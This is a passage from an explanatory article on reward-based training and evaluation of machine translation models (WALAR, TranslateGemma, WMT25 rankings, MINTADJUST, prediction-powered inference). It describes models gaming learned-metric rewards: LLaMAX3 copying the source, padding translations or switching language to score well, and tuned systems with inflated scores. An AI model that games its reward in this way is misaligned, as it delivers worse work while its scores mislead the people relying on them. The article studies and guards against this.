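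| English–Spanish, on drug-resistant tuberculosis | A Portuguese translation | −1.85 |
| The same | A Spanish translation with an invented sentence about antibiotics | −3.11 |
| French–German, on obeying one's superiors | An Italian translation | −0.35 |
| The same | A French paraphrase of the source | −0.37 |
| The same | A German translation with added details | −0.29 |

A minor error counts for one point on this scale, so MetricX scored the Italian text as nearly perfect German. xCOMET has the same weakness. Without a reference, it gave the Korean translation 97.9 out of 100 and the repeated Chinese one 90.0.

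Liu and colleagues attribute the high score for repetition to the way MetricX and xCOMET read all their input texts as one sequence, with or without a reference. When a translation appears twice, the metric may treat the second copy as a reference, which the first copy matches exactly. In an early experiment, a model with 0.5 billion parameters ended up repeating every translation. The 8-billion-parameter models never did this.

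When LLaMAX3, one of those larger models, was trained with MetricX as the only reward, the share of its output in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%. It often just repeated the source, and MetricX can give an exact copy a perfect score. A copy contains no mistranslations, omissions or clumsy phrases, and MetricX-24's input doesn't name the target language. MetricX-25's input does, which might help, but this experiment didn't include that version.

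### Repairing the reward

WALAR keeps MetricX but adds two checks. For a source x and translation y, the reward is

r = −25 if y is in the wrong language

r = MetricX(x, y) + 20 × F otherwise

F measures how well the words of the two texts match. A multilingual model turns each word into a vector, and a program pairs source and translation words whose vectors are similar enough in both directions. P is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the translation, and R is the same number divided by the number of words in the source. They combine as

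F = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Added text lowers P and omitted text lowers R. But source words copied into the translation match themselves perfectly, so rewarding F could encourage the model to mix languages. To prevent this, a second program finds and masks passages in another language before the reward is computed.

The next table applies the formula to three outputs for the gymnastics sentence. The MetricX scores for the padded and Korean outputs are real. The values of F and the MetricX score of the faithful translation are invented for illustration.

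| Output | MetricX | F | Advantage, MetricX only | Repaired reward | Advantage, repaired reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful Chinese translation | −2.50 | 0.85 | −1.05 | 14.50 | 0.78 |
| Chinese translation with an added clause | −2.05 | 0.70 | 1.35 | 11.95 | 0.64 |
| Korean translation | −2.36 | Not used | −0.30 | −25 | −1.41 |

With MetricX alone, training would make the padded translation more probable and the faithful one less probable. The repaired reward ranks the faithful translation higher, but the two advantages are nearly equal because the −25 for the Korean output increases the standard deviation. If the group contained only the two Chinese outputs, the advantages would be 1 for the faithful translation and −1 for the padded one. The word-matching score therefore has its full effect only once wrong-language output is rare.

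Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the reward by training LLaMAX3 with and without them. The quality scores below are averages over translation in both directions between seven languages and about 100 others. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits all languages into word pieces with the same tokeniser. The xCOMET scores used a reference here, and output in the wrong language got the lowest possible xCOMET score.

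| Reward | spBLEU | xCOMET | Wrong language | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.3 | 67.6 | 7.7% | 83 |
| MetricX only | 2.4 | 0.1 | 92.4% | 40 |
| MetricX and language check | 13.0 | 71.9 | 4.0% | 79 |
| Full WALAR reward | 19.5 | 71.3 | 4.4% | 65 |
| Human references | – | – | 0% | 62 |

The language check stopped the collapse, but without word matching in the reward, the model's spBLEU was still lower than before training. Its xCOMET score didn't reflect this problem and was even higher than that of the model trained on the full reward. The researchers attribute the lower spBLEU to added text, but length can't be the whole explanation because the untrained model's output was even longer.

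The researchers didn't try the language check and word matching without MetricX, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the learned metric contributes. The weight of 20 also matters. On validation data, spBLEU rose from 12.9 to 19.7 as the weight went from 0 to 20, then fell to 16.7 at 25. They needed reference translations to measure this, so developing the method took references even though training didn't.

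The full reward improved all three models they trained:

| Model | spBLEU before | spBLEU after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 13.75 | 14.25 |
| TranslateGemma, 4 billion | 16.01 | 16.97 |
| LLaMAX3, 8 billion | 17.27 | 19.49 |

After training, LLaMAX3's average score from Gemini 3 Flash, judging with a reference, rose from 57.3 to 67.0 out of 100. Output in the wrong language again got the lowest score, but the share of such output fell by only about 3 percentage points, which would account for roughly 2 of the nearly 10 points gained.

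Native speakers compared LLaMAX3's translations before and after training in two directions. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model 42% of the time and the original 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. Training therefore improved the translations in these directions, though the model still needs to get much better. The much smaller NLLB-200 scored 24.3 on spBLEU.

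The researchers also tried a simpler method than GRPO. They had LLaMAX3 write 32 translations of each sentence, used the WALAR reward to choose the best one, and trained the model to imitate it. This produced 70% of GRPO's gain in spBLEU but only 36% of its gain in MetricX. MetricX was part of the reward, so some of GRPO's additional MetricX gain may be inflation.

### A simpler reward on 13 languages

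Two months after WALAR, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, reported success with a reward that had neither of its checks. They trained NLLB-200 with GRPO to translate English into 13 languages, using about 1,000 English sentences and 12 outputs for each. The reward was

r = ½ × (LaBSE + CometKiwi)

LaBSE is a model that turns sentences in different languages into vectors. Its score here is the similarity between the source's vector and the translation's. This score guards against fluent translations that change the meaning.

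The main measure was chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words and played no part in the reward. It rose for all 13 languages with both sizes of NLLB they tried. These are some of the results for the larger one, with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Target language | chrF++ before | Change in chrF++ | Change in COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 14.47 | +5.03 | +0.086 |
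| Basque | 49.88 | +2.57 | +0.010 |
| Swahili | 58.96 | +2.30 | +0.008 |
| Tibetan | 26.45 | +1.33 | −0.002 |
| Bengali | 47.80 | +1.13 | +0.001 |
| Arabic | 54.38 | +0.68 | +0.003 |
| Yoruba | 24.52 | +0.12 | −0.006 |

For comparison, they also trained the smaller NLLB, with 600 million parameters, to imitate human translations of the same sentences. After three passes through the data, this model scored higher on chrF++ than the one trained with GRPO for 10 of the 13 languages, so good translations are still the better training material where they exist.

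The researchers suspect gaming in Yoruba because COMET-22 fell by 0.006 while chrF++ barely rose. That fall is weak evidence by itself, especially for a language that learned metrics may not handle well. In a longer run on news text, both scores similarly fell slightly. When the researchers trained the smaller model on Spanish sources instead, Yoruba had gained 0.11 chrF++ points at an earlier checkpoint but had lost 3.43 by the end of training. Continuing to train on the reward clearly made the translations worse, though nobody identified which weakness of the reward was responsible.

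Most of the gains were too small for people to notice. One annotator per language compared about 50 translations by the smaller model with the original NLLB's:

| Target language | Change in chrF++ | Preferred GRPO | Preferred original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | +3.94 | 68% | 8% |
| Bengali | +1.98 | 20% | 31% |
| Turkish | +0.91 | 42% | 42% |
| Polish | +0.41 | 35% | 41% |

Only the preference for Traditional Chinese was statistically significant. NLLB often confuses the Traditional and Simplified scripts, so some of that gain may come from using the right characters more often. Using the right characters would still help readers, but it is an easier problem than translating more accurately.

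### What separates success from collapse

The LaBSE and CometKiwi reward has the same weakness that ruined LLaMAX3. A copy of the source has the same LaBSE vector as the source, so it gets a perfect similarity score, and the reward doesn't check the output's language. Yet Garcia-Estrada and colleagues report no shift toward copying. Evidently, a flaw in the reward does harm only if the model produces outputs that exploit it during training.

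Whether raising the score also improves the translations depends partly on the starting model. GRPO can only reinforce translations that the model sometimes writes. If all eight outputs are bad, the highest-scoring one may be the one that best exploits the metric's flaws. Only the 0.5-billion-parameter model repeated whole translations. He et al. found that larger models gained more from training on a reward, and that a model without general pretraining gained nothing. WALAR's three models fit the same pattern, as the one that started with the highest spBLEU gained the most.

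Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude the opposite, that gains are largest where the starting quality is lowest, but their own figures contradict this. Leaving out Traditional Chinese because of the script problem, they report a correlation of 0.67 between the starting chrF++ and the gain, which means that languages with higher starting scores tended to gain more. chrF++ isn't strictly comparable between languages, so this is weak evidence either way, but it gives no reason to expect the biggest improvement in the weakest languages.

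The metric also has to work in the target language. Before training, the researchers tested how well each part of their reward ranked six versions of a translation, from the human reference down to nonsense. Both parts did well for most languages. For Tibetan, the strength of the correlation with the correct order was 0.89 for LaBSE but only 0.12 for CometKiwi, so half of the reward was almost noise. This test needs only about 50 sentences with references, and a developer who ran it would have seen good reason not to use CometKiwi for Tibetan.

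However, passing it doesn't guarantee a gain. Arabic had the best result of all 13 languages on the combined reward, but the smaller model gained only 0.08 chrF++ points. Ranking a good translation above a deliberately damaged one is much easier than choosing among 12 similar outputs.

Training for too long also hurt Tibetan translation. With about 3,000 steps, the smaller model gained 3.01 chrF++ points. In a run of 10,000 steps on news text, the best checkpoint gained 2.47 points, but by the end the model's chrF++ score had fallen below 2. The researchers attribute this to GRPO's formula. They think that as the 12 outputs became more alike, their rewards became nearly equal, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation turned noise into large updates. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the formula.

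Penalizing the model for drifting from its original version didn't always prevent collapse. Liu and colleagues used such a penalty in all their GRPO runs, including the one that collapsed. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues tried four strengths, including zero, and the best chrF++ varied by only 0.19 points for Basque and 0.61 for Traditional Chinese. But they tested only those two languages, neither of which had collapsed, and compared the best checkpoints, so a stronger penalty might still have prevented the Tibetan failure.

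Their training also restrained the models because it changed only small added components and left NLLB's own parameters frozen. This may be why their NLLB kept translating into the right language while He and colleagues' NLLB of the same size did not. But the two projects also used different rewards, learning rates and numbers of translation directions trained together, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

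For now, it is safest to start with a model that already translates reasonably well, and to add a check that the output is in the target language to any reference-free reward. Developers should save checkpoints often and choose between them using a metric that isn't part of the reward, such as chrF on a few hundred reference translations. A sudden change in average output length is a useful early warning.

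### Rewards in recent systems

Recent projects rarely rely on a single reference-free metric. Among those that Garcia-Estrada and colleagues review, one combines CometKiwi with BLEU, and another combines COMET with the translation model's own judgements. A third translates the output back into the source language and rewards a close match to the original.

Companies don't always disclose the reward they use in training. *Hy-MT3* presents the latest of Tencent's Hunyuan translation models but doesn't state theirs. On 5,000 real-world texts, Tencent's own judge, TransRubric, gave the largest model 91.3, compared with 83.6 for its predecessor. Because the reward is undisclosed, outsiders can't tell whether a judge related to TransRubric helped train the model. Human evaluators rated the model highest for translating video games, at 89.6 out of 100 against 88.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The game team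 that helped design this test also helped collect the training data, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of text.

Google disclosed much more about its open TranslateGemma models. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning of Google's general Gemma 3 models, followed by reinforcement learning with five rewards:

| Reward | What it uses | What it measures |
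|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | Source and candidate | Overall quality |
| AutoMQM, built on Gemma 3 | Source and candidate | Individual errors |
| chrF | Candidate and a synthetic reference | Overlap with the reference |
| Naturalness judge | Source and candidate | Phrases that a native speaker wouldn't write |
| General reward model | Many kinds of task | Reasoning, following instructions and other abilities |

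MetricX gives the whole translation one score, which training applies equally to every token. AutoMQM and the naturalness judge mark particular phrases, so training can penalise only the tokens in those phrases. chrF makes it harder to get a high reward with text unrelated to the reference. But each synthetic reference was picked by MetricX score from 128 Gemini candidates, so chrF isn't fully independent of MetricX.

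Google compared the finished models with Gemma 3 on 55 language pairs. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the average MetricX penalty fell from 4.04 to 3.09 and COMET-22 rose from 83.1 to 84.4. Professional translators then marked errors in ten pairs. These are the average MQM penalties, where lower is better:

| Direction | Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 12B | TranslateGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
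| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 15.8 | 8.7 |
| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 15.7 | 13.4 |

The larger TranslateGemma beat Gemma 3 in seven translation directions, which is good evidence that the training as a whole worked. The TranslateGemma report doesn't compare it with a model that had only supervised fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much the five rewards contributed.

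For English–German, the MetricX penalty fell from 1.63 to 1.19, but the translators found no improvement. Japanese–English translations got worse because the model mistranslated more names, although other kinds of error became rarer. Learned metrics are known to penalise wrong names too lightly, so the rewards may have allowed these mistakes to increase, but supervised fine-tuning could also be the cause.

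The smaller TranslateGemma shows a wider gap between automatic scores and human judgement. Both MetricX and COMET-22 gave the 12-billion-parameter model a better average score than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and *TranslateGemma Technical Report* presents this as a gain in efficiency. The translators found the smaller model worse in seven of the ten directions and better in two. The automatic and human tests used different texts and languages, which may explain part of the disagreement. But MetricX was also used to select the training data and as a reward during training, so the smaller model's better MetricX score is weak evidence that a company could switch to it without losing quality.

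## Checking whether a higher score means a better translation

TranslateGemma's 12-billion-parameter model got better automatic scores than a model more than twice its size, but translators judged its translations worse in most translation directions. Four checks, starting with the easiest, help to tell whether a higher score reflects a better translation.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
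|---|---|---|
| Find out which metrics shaped the training data, the training and the decoding | Scores that aren't independent evidence | Undisclosed use, and whether quality improved anyway |
| Inspect the output's language, script, length, repetitions and numbers | Copying, padding and collapse | Fluent translations with the wrong meaning |
| Score with metrics of a different kind | A gain confined to one family of metrics | A flaw that all the metrics share |
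| Have people compare a random sample without knowing which system is which | Whether the translations improved | Small differences, rare errors and anything outside the annotators' instructions |

WMT's 2025 evaluation is a good case for trying out these checks, because metrics and people ranked the same systems.

### Two rankings of the same systems

The automatic ranking, called AutoRank, combined five metrics for most language pairs. Two were reference-free LLM judges that used the GEMBA prompt, one running on GPT-4.1 and the other on Command A, a model from the company Cohere. The other three were learned metrics: MetricX-24 and xCOMET, both with references, and CometKiwi. To put a system's score x on a common scale, the organisers calculated

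z = (x − median) / (best − 25th percentile)

where the median, the best score and the 25th percentile come from all the systems' scores on that metric. They averaged the five z values and rescaled the result so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the number of systems. Learned metrics therefore had three of the five votes.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warned of a bias towards reranked systems. Combining several metrics was meant to reduce this bias, but learned metrics tend to agree with one another, and some teams had used GEMBA itself as a reward.

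The organisers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would judge. They took the eight highest-ranked "constrained" systems (open models of at most 20 billion parameters) and then the highest-ranked of the rest, up to about 18 systems per language pair. Systems that were not chosen kept their automatic rank as their official result.

AutoRank placed Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, first in 15 of 16 language pairs. In the human ranking, published in November 2025, it tied for first in only two, English–Italian and English–Korean. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, suggest that the model's training may explain the difference. The training used GRPO with two rewards, the largest xCOMET and GEMBA running on DeepSeek V3, and AutoRank included metrics closely related to both.

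Other systems changed rank too. The human ranks below are ranges because some neighbouring systems were too close to separate, and these ranks count the human translation as an entry.

| System | Direction | AutoRank position | Human rank | Reported use of metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | English–Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | xCOMET and GEMBA as rewards |
| In2x | English–Japanese | 2 | 9–16 | MBR decoding |
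| Algharb | English–Chinese | 4 | 1 | MBR and reference-free metrics |
| Claude 4 | English–Chinese | 12 | 2–5 | None reported |

Algharb shows that a team can use metrics heavily and still produce excellent translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT's training had inflated its scores, but people still ranked it first among the constrained entries in 10 language pairs, so much of its quality was real.

For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers used chrF++ alone because nobody had established that the other metrics work for these languages. For Bhojpuri, the top three systems on chrF++ were also the top three machine systems in the human ranking. For Maasai, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on chrF++ and sixth with the human judges, but neither ranking means much because the judges gave no entry more than 10 out of 100, not even the professional translation, and their scores barely agreed with each other.

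### Which metrics touched the system

A metric can influence a system when developers use it to filter training data, choose synthetic translations, build preference pairs, set rewards, pick a checkpoint or select the final output. On their WMT25 forms, 11 teams reported MBR decoding, nine reported some other use of reference-free metrics, and 15 reported elaborate data filtering, which could involve CometKiwi or an LLM judge.

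Some of this influence is easy to overlook, because CometKiwi could shape a team's system without the team running the metric. The organisers distributed most of the recommended training data with CometKiwi scores attached, and teams could use those scores to filter it. AutoRank included a larger CometKiwi model. The experiments on metric interference found that filtering distorts scores much less than MBR does, so how a team used a metric matters as well as whether it used one.

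The list should include close relatives of each metric, which for COMET are CometKiwi, xCOMET and, to a lesser extent, MetricX. An LLM judge is related to any system that uses the same model as a reward, a source of synthetic translations or a starting point. If a developer doesn't disclose how a system was trained, the safest assumption is that training involved the popular learned metrics.

### Warning signs in the output

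The next step is to run the old and new systems on the same texts and compare the outputs. A program can count empty and repeated translations, check that numbers match those in the source, and compare each translation's length with its source's. If the new system's translations are 20% longer, someone should look for padding. A change in length can also be an improvement, as with WALAR, whose output became shorter and closer in length to the human references.

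Kocmi and colleagues ran a language-identification program on every WMT25 system and flagged a system if the program identified more than 10% of its translations into a given language as being in the wrong language. They flagged 13 systems for Serbian in the Latin script, mostly because the program confused Serbian with Croatian and Bosnian. When they converted the same texts to Cyrillic, the program recognised them correctly. The flags for Marathi were more serious, because some outputs contained a lot of Hindi. A flag is therefore a reason to read a few of the translations, but it doesn't prove on its own that they are in the wrong language.

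Wrong-language checks can also miss translations into the wrong variety of a language. Many systems translated into Modern Standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian Arabic, and a program that treats all Arabic as one language would accept those translations.

### Comparing different kinds of metric

Two WMT25 entries allow an unusually direct comparison. The organisers ran Command A with a general translation prompt, and one team entered CommandA-WMT, a version of the same model with preference tuning and MBR decoding. These are their average scores, where higher is always better:

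| Score | Egyptian Arabic, original | Egyptian Arabic, tuned | Czech, original | Czech, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.533 | 0.621 | 0.609 | 0.645 |
| xCOMET | 0.238 | 0.311 | 0.524 | 0.594 |
| MetricX-24 | −8.5 | −7.0 | −7.6 | −6.0 |
| Command A as judge | 75.8 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 80.0 | 75.4 | 82.5 | 86.2 |
| Human judges | 74.0 | 34.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |

All three learned metrics rose by similar amounts in both languages. The human score also rose for Czech, but it fell by more than half for Egyptian Arabic. GPT-4.1's score was the only automatic one that also fell for Egyptian Arabic. The Command A judge, which uses the same model as both systems, scored the tuned version higher.

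Using Modern Standard Arabic probably explains much of the fall. The two entries may also have used different prompts, so tuning on metrics may not be the only cause. In all six other directions where people judged both versions, the tuned one did better on AutoRank. Its human score was higher in five of them and slightly lower in Czech–German.

A disagreement between families of metrics is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't show how much translation quality has fallen. For Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1's score fell by 4.6 points, while the human score fell by 39.4. GPT-4.1 also gave Shy-hunyuan-MT's Arabic translations 75.0, but people gave them 3.2.

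It is also normal for metrics to disagree about single paragraphs. When Kocmi and colleagues ranked the systems' translations of each paragraph by each metric and divided the rankings into tenths, at least two metrics placed the same translation six or more tenths apart in 24% of cases. Contradictory scores therefore suggest a problem only if the metrics disagree more often about the new system than about ordinary ones.

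A lexical metric is the easiest independent check because few developers optimise for it now. But a fall in chrF may only mean that the new system words things differently from the reference, as with MBR and BLEURT in 2021. Pombal and colleagues compared Tower, the 2024 system that used COMET for MBR decoding, with the other systems in that year's evaluation. Although COMET was biased because it had chosen Tower's translations, its soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) was 0.83, far higher than chrF's 0.60.

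Someone who knows both languages can often find out why chrF fell by reading 20 or 30 translations where it fell most and the suspect metric rose most. The fall is harmless if these are good paraphrases, but the other metric's gain is doubtful if they contain wrong names or invented details. Because these are extreme cases, they can explain why the metrics disagree but can't show how common each kind of change is.

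### Correcting the inflated scores

MINTADJUST, the correction that Pombal and colleagues propose, estimates what the compromised metric's scores would have been without interference. It needs no human scores. Suppose a system used COMET to choose its translations. The method works as follows:

1. Score translations from a system that didn't use COMET with both COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a small model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores.
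3. Give that model the other scores of every system in the comparison, and use its predictions in place of COMET.

A random forest, which averages the results of 1,000 small decision trees, predicts each selected translation's COMET score from its chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores. If ordinary translations with the same combination of scores usually get about 0.84 on COMET, the model predicts about 0.84 for the selected translation, even if COMET gave it 0.88.

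The researchers tested it on Tower's entry in 11 WMT24 language pairs. They trained the prediction model on Tower's greedy translations, which no metric had selected. The table shows SPA for comparisons between Tower and all the other systems, and for comparisons with only GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Method | All systems | Three strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
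| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| WMT24-style automatic ranking | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Across all systems, the correction made practically no difference. It helped a little against the strong systems, where the choice is hardest, but even there its accuracy was much closer to the 0.5 expected from guessing than to 1. Switching to MetricX or xCOMET was slightly worse than keeping the compromised metric.

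Some versions did better, and the best reached an SPA of 0.866 over all systems. It was trained on translations from all the other systems and used only reference-based metrics as inputs. But it was the best of 18 combinations the researchers tried on the same data, so it may not do as well on a new system.

MINTADJUST also requires knowing which metric to correct, and the metrics it uses as inputs may be inflated too. In the Egyptian Arabic example, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX all rose together, so a prediction based on them would probably have risen too. The method can also remove a real improvement if COMET detects it and the other metrics don't. The test covered one system that had used MBR, so it doesn't show whether the correction works after training with a reward.

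### How large a difference people notice

Even without interference, a gain can be too small to matter. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) estimated how often people agree with a metric's choice between two systems, depending on the gap between their scores. According to the figures Pombal and colleagues cite, with COMET scores multiplied by 100, people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time when it leads by more than 1 point, and about 95% of the time when it leads by almost 2.

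These percentages describe choices between whole systems, so a lead of 1 point doesn't mean that 90% of the sentences got better. The percentages are most useful for dismissing small gains between ordinary systems, such as a lead of 0.1, even when the gain is statistically significant.

The thresholds fail for tuned systems because they come from comparisons in which nobody had deliberately raised either system's score. MBR with COMET raised Tower's English–Chinese score by more than 1 point, which would normally mean better than 90% agreement, but part of that gain came from the metric's errors. The size of that part depends on the number of candidates, the metric and the system, so no single higher threshold would work in every case. Another metric's threshold is safer only if that metric had no connection with the system.

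### Asking people

For a decision that matters, people need to compare the two systems. They should see both translations of the same source in random order, without system names, and with enough context to judge them. The sources should be a random sample of the texts the system will actually translate. WMT25 instead had people judge the half of its texts on which the systems' translations differed most. This ranks many systems efficiently, but it can exaggerate the average difference between two.

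Annotators also need to know what counts as an error. WMT25 asked for Serbian translations in Cyrillic, but some systems used the Latin script, which Serbian readers use just as easily. Some annotators marked every word as wrong, and their scores for such segments ranged from 10 to 90. UvA-MT, which wrote almost entirely in Latin script, officially scored 76.2, compared with 90.0 for Claude 4. When an experienced researcher later re-annotated 40 documents from nine entries, the two systems scored about the same. A team should decide beforehand whether the wrong script or dialect is a serious error for its readers.

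Having at least some segments judged twice helps show whether a score difference depends on who judged the translations. In WMT25, the correlation between annotators on a shared set of translations was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for English–Chinese. The large fall in CommandA-WMT's Arabic score is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of annotators, but a gap of a point or two in Chinese could well be.

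*WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that, for 2026, WMT had stopped using metrics to decide which systems people would judge. WMT planned to exclude only broken systems and, if there were far too many entries, the worst unconstrained ones (WMT, 2026). The change prevents a metric from excluding a good system before anyone reads its translations. Command A could easily have been excluded this way. It ranked only 15th on AutoRank for Egyptian Arabic, but human judges placed it third, behind the human translation and GPT-4.1.

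Judging everything equally would cost too much, so the organisers planned to concentrate on the strongest systems as results came in. Machine Translate lists the findings paper with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, several of whom also organise WMT, describe how such a method can work in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026). People first judge a few translations from every system. A program then picks the next system to judge, with each system's chance proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With three systems, the leader would have a 55% chance of being picked next, the second 27% and the third 18%.

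Systems then have scores on different texts, some harder than others. To keep the comparison fair, the program treats each score as the system's quality plus an adjustment for the text's difficulty, and uses this to estimate the missing scores. Because the ranks come from human scores, a high COMET score doesn't help a system here. The rule works well for finding the best system but leaves more uncertainty about the order of the weaker ones.

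### Combining a few human scores with many metric scores

A team comparing two systems might have 1,000 test segments and money to have people judge 100. It can still use metric scores for the other 900, even if the metric is biased. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* adapts a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to do this. The estimated human lead of the new system is

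estimate = H + λ × (M_rest − M_judged)

H is the new system's average lead in human scores on the judged segments. M_judged is its average lead in metric scores on the same segments, and M_rest is its average metric lead on the unjudged segments. The weight λ depends on how closely the metric follows the human scores.

Suppose the results look like this, with both kinds of score on a 100-point scale:

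| | 100 judged segments | 900 other segments |
|---|---|---|
| Average human lead | 2.0 | Unknown |
| Average metric lead | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The metric lead is a point higher on the judged segments than on the rest, so the judged sample was probably a little kind to the new system. To calculate λ, we need to know how much the leads vary from segment to segment. Say the standard deviation is 20 for the human leads and 10 for the metric leads, and the correlation between them is 0.6. The best weight is then

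λ = 0.6 × (20 / 10) / (1 + 100 / 900) = 1.08

and the estimate is 2.0 + 1.08 × (5.0 − 6.0) = 0.9.

Suppose that training on the metric had added 4 points to each of the new system's metric scores. Without that inflation, the two metric leads would have been 2.0 and 1.0. The difference between them would still be −1.0, so the estimate would still be 0.9. Constant inflation cancels out because the method uses the metric only to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

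The 95% confidence intervals show why this matters:

| Scores used | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Metric only, 1,000 segments | 5.1 | 4.5 to 5.7 |
| Human only, 100 segments | 2.0 | −1.9 to 5.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | −2.3 to 4.1 |

The metric alone gives a precise estimate of the difference in metric scores, which may not reflect the difference in translation quality. With both metric and human scores, the interval still includes zero, so the team hasn't shown that the new system is better. But the interval is narrower than with human scores alone, and matching that precision without the metric would take about 148 human-judged segments.

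When there are many unjudged segments, the share of human work saved is roughly the square of the correlation, or 36% here. Selection or training can weaken that correlation, and then the metric saves less work. The estimated average remains correct as long as the judged segments are a random sample, which they would not be if they were chosen because the metrics disagree most on them.

The method worked in simulations on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. Intervals based on GEMBA scores alone contained the true difference in human scores only about 30% of the time, when they should have done so 95% of the time. Adding a small sample of human scores brought this close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those based on human scores alone. MetricX narrowed them more than BLEU did.

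With very small samples, the standard significance test can too often report differences that don't exist, because it relies on rough estimates of the variation and the correlation. The paper offers a permutation test as a safer alternative. It randomly flips the signs of the differences many times to see how large a lead chance alone could produce. The paper also found that both systems should translate the same texts, because using separate texts for each system raised the variance of the combined estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

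Confirming a small gain still takes many judged segments. In the example, narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 384 without the metric, or about 246 with the metric and a large supply of unjudged text. A loss as large as CommandA-WMT's in Egyptian Arabic would probably show up in the first few dozen segments.
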